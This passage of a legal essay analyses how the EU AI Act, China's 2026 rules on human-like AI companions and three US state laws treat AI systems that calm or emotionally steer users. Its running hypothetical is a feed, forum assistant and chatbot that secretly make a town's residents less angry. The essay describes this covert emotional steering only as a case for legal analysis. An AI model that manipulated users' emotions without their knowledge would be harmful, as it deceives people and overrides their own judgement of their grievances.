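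A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm. The residents' distress wouldn't qualify them for its protection, because the Commission excludes grievances and loneliness on the grounds that anyone may experience them.

### Secret influence that does no harm

One of the European Commission's examples closely resembles well-meant calming. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier life and help them give up smoking. They may feel some temporary discomfort and stress, but the benefits to their health outweigh it. The Commission concludes that the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't cover it. Another example is a music service that detects listeners' moods and avoids playing them too many depressing songs.

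The European ban therefore covers secret influence only when it is likely to do serious harm. A resident who sleeps better because of a calmer feed may still have been wronged, but the ban gives her no remedy unless such harm was also likely.

There are good reasons to limit the ban to harmful manipulation. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly for that reason. A law that imposed such fines for every influence that bypasses reasoning might apply even to lullaby apps. But lawmakers could have written a lesser rule for harmless manipulation, such as a duty to disclose it. Zhong et al. (2024), in *Regulating AI*, discuss criticism that Article 5 protects people too little and propose stronger wording.

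Good intentions don't excuse a company whose system causes harm. In another of the Commission's examples, a chatbot meant to encourage healthy living pushes vulnerable users to exercise without rest or water, and one of them has a heart attack. If the company could have foreseen this and didn't take proper precautions, it broke the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise emphasises that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate. So a company that calmed the town to protect its advertisers would be in the same legal position as one that did so to protect the utility's staff, if their systems had the same effects.

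Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, makes an exception for lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, for example by obtaining the patient's explicit consent. A clinic could use subliminal techniques to treat a mental illness if the patient had agreed. The chatbot's maker probably couldn't rely on this exception, since a mother who is worried about poisoned water isn't ill. But the maker doesn't need it, because helping her sleep does no significant harm. Somewhat oddly, the Commission mentions consent when it discusses the clinic but not when it discusses the chatbot that secretly helps people stop smoking.

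Other European laws may cover some of what the ban on manipulation misses. Consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive business practices whether or not they cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose how they recommend content, and the largest ones must also assess the risks their algorithms pose to society. A platform that told nobody about its new ranking rule might face more legal risk under these laws than under the ban on manipulation.

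### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies without proof of manipulation or harm, and a kind purpose rarely exempts a system. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an employer may not analyse faces and voices in video meetings to prevent conflict in a team or to detect burnout. It may measure stress if, for instance, a dangerous machine could injure a distracted worker, but it may not then use the data to judge the worker's performance.

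The Commission gives two main reasons for this strictness. The technology is unreliable, partly because people express emotions differently, and employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring. The second reason resembles Pettit's objection to a kindly master. That reason would also apply to a platform that most of a town depends on for news, but the ban doesn't cover such platforms.

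The ban is also limited to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces, voices or the rhythm of someone's typing. The wording of a message isn't biometric data, so an employer could scan everything its staff write for signs of anger without breaking the ban, though data protection law might prevent it. All three systems in the town analyse text, so the ban wouldn't affect them even if people used them at work.

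A call centre may not track its workers' anger, but this rule lets it track callers' anger to help the workers cope. So software like SoftBank's, which softens angry voices, would probably be allowed. If the software inferred callers' emotions from their voices, it would count as "high-risk" under the Act and have to meet stricter requirements.

### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, adding bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. They don't change the rule on manipulation.

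Two other changes matter more for calming. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028, so outside work and school, companies that read emotions from voices have longer to prepare. The Commission also gained the power to enforce the Act against AI systems built into very large platforms. If the platform in the water case were big enough, the Commission could investigate its ranking under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

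Companies got more time to meet some of the Act's requirements, but its transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A chatbot's maker must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine, and a company that reads emotions from voices must generally tell the people concerned. Neither duty would require a platform to reveal that it ranks angry text lower.

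### China's duty to calm

In April 2026 five Chinese government bodies issued rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as companion chatbots. The rules took effect on 15 July. Their official aims include protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*).

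Article 8 forbids providers from using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their lawful rights and interests. It also forbids them from flattering users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to control users' psychology, replace their social lives or make them addicted.

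Other articles require providers to step in. The table follows the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| What the provider discovers | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Extreme emotion | Promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help |
| A major financial loss, under way or already suffered | Intervene, for example by offering assistance, and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
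| Clear signs of danger to life or health, such as a suicide attempt | The same |
| Signs of excessive dependence | Remind the user prominently that a machine is producing the replies |
| Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user how long they have been using the service |

The first three duties come from Article 13. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, say the duty to contact someone applies when necessary, but the translation doesn't include that qualification. An unqualified duty could be awkward for a user who, for example, has lost his savings to a fraudster and is talking to a chatbot because he can't yet face telling his wife, who is his emergency contact.

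### Whether the Chinese rules fit together

The law can consistently forbid companies to control people's psychology and order them to calm people down, because a company can respond to extreme distress without making emotional control the purpose of its product. Article 13 also requires the chatbot to encourage people to seek help. A chatbot that told a panicking mother to breathe slowly and then take her daughter to the clinic would comply with all three articles.

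They are harder to reconcile when someone is furious for a good reason. The rules don't define extreme emotion, and they neither make an exception for emotions that fit the facts nor let users decline to be calmed. Suppose the father tells a companion chatbot that he can't stop shaking with rage at the managers. Article 13 may require the provider to calm him. But if he becomes so calm that he misses the deadline for claiming compensation, he has made a poor decision that damages his interests. The provider would then have broken Article 8 if its soothing words counted as manipulation, which the rules don't define either.

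A cautious provider would probably calm him anyway. Article 8 also bans content that spreads rumours or stirs up antagonism between groups, which China's 2025 campaign against negative emotions also targeted. Until the utility's emails become public, an official could treat the father's accusation as a rumour, so helping him write it could get the provider into trouble, while suggesting a breathing exercise almost certainly wouldn't. Software that detects distress also makes many mistakes, which gives the provider a reason to err on the side of too much calming.

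Article 10 is stricter than European law in one respect, because it forbids an aim even if nobody is harmed. A company might break it as soon as it sets out to make its users 20 per cent less angry. But larger providers must report to regulators on how well they identify and handle users in extreme situations. To do well in these reports, a company may end up training its chatbot to keep people calm, which is close to the goal that Article 10 forbids.

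### Who is exempt in China

The rules don't apply to customer service, factual question answering, work assistants, education or research if the service involves no continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that the rules probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

The platform in the water case would be exempt because a feed doesn't imitate a person. The forum assistant would probably be exempt too, since it only suggests wording. The chatbot is harder to classify. 段 and colleagues treat continuity as the crucial feature, so on their reading the rules cover a companion that someone talks to every night but not a single exchange with a customer service bot. A general chatbot that both answers tax questions and comforts people falls somewhere in between. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and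 汪 (2026) criticise the rules' definitions and argue that providers should also consider users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection.

China's only specific duty to calm people therefore applies to the type of system that is easiest to defend, and not to secret changes in a feed. Since April 2026, however, separate rules have required an expert ethics review for the development of algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes. These rules could well cover a feed-ranking formula designed to calm a town. The reviewers would consider the formula's transparency and its effect on human welfare, but they could still approve it.

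The fines for breaking the chatbot rules are tiny by European standards. Where no other law sets a penalty, they go up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations or refusing to correct a problem, and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. Regulators can go further and stop a provider from registering new users or order it to close the service, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules. Providers must also file a safety assessment before they launch a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. The rules are less than five months old, so it is too early to know how strictly officials will enforce them or what they will treat as extreme emotion.

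### Three American states

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so states have made their own rules for chatbots.

| State | In effect since | Main rules | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; they may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations or detect clients' emotions | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York | November 2025 | AI companions must regularly tell users they aren't human, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services | Up to $15,000 a day |
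| California | January 2026 | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and disclose that they are AI if users might think otherwise; minors get extra protection | Users who are harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

None of these laws was written for feeds or for assistants that reword posts, so the platform and the forum could continue what they were doing. In New York and California, a companion chatbot could help the woman sleep as long as it met the rules on disclosure and suicide. Neither state requires the chatbot to calm her or limits how it does so.

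In Illinois, whether a chatbot is legal depends largely on what its maker claims to offer. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so a breathing exercise in a general chatbot is probably legal, while the same exercise from a product advertised as an AI therapist is not. Therabot would have trouble there despite its good trial results, because the law forbids even a licensed therapist to leave the therapeutic conversation to software. Patients in Illinois can hold a licensed person responsible for their treatment, but people who can't find or afford a therapist may get no treatment at all.

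*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the New York and California laws with a draft of China's rules. According to the paper, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let users decide what relationship they have with it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships and social values as well. Illinois law doesn't fit this description of the American approach very well, because it stops a competent adult from choosing a machine as a therapist even if she understands the risks.

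American courts may go further than these laws. 段 and colleagues describe a Florida case in which a federal court let a product liability claim against the companion service Character.AI proceed. At that early stage, the court did not accept that free speech rules automatically protect whatever a chatbot writes. If such claims succeed, companies could have to pay for harm caused by their chatbots' design. But a resident whose feed made her less angry without her knowledge, and who slept better because of it, would struggle to show that it had harmed her.
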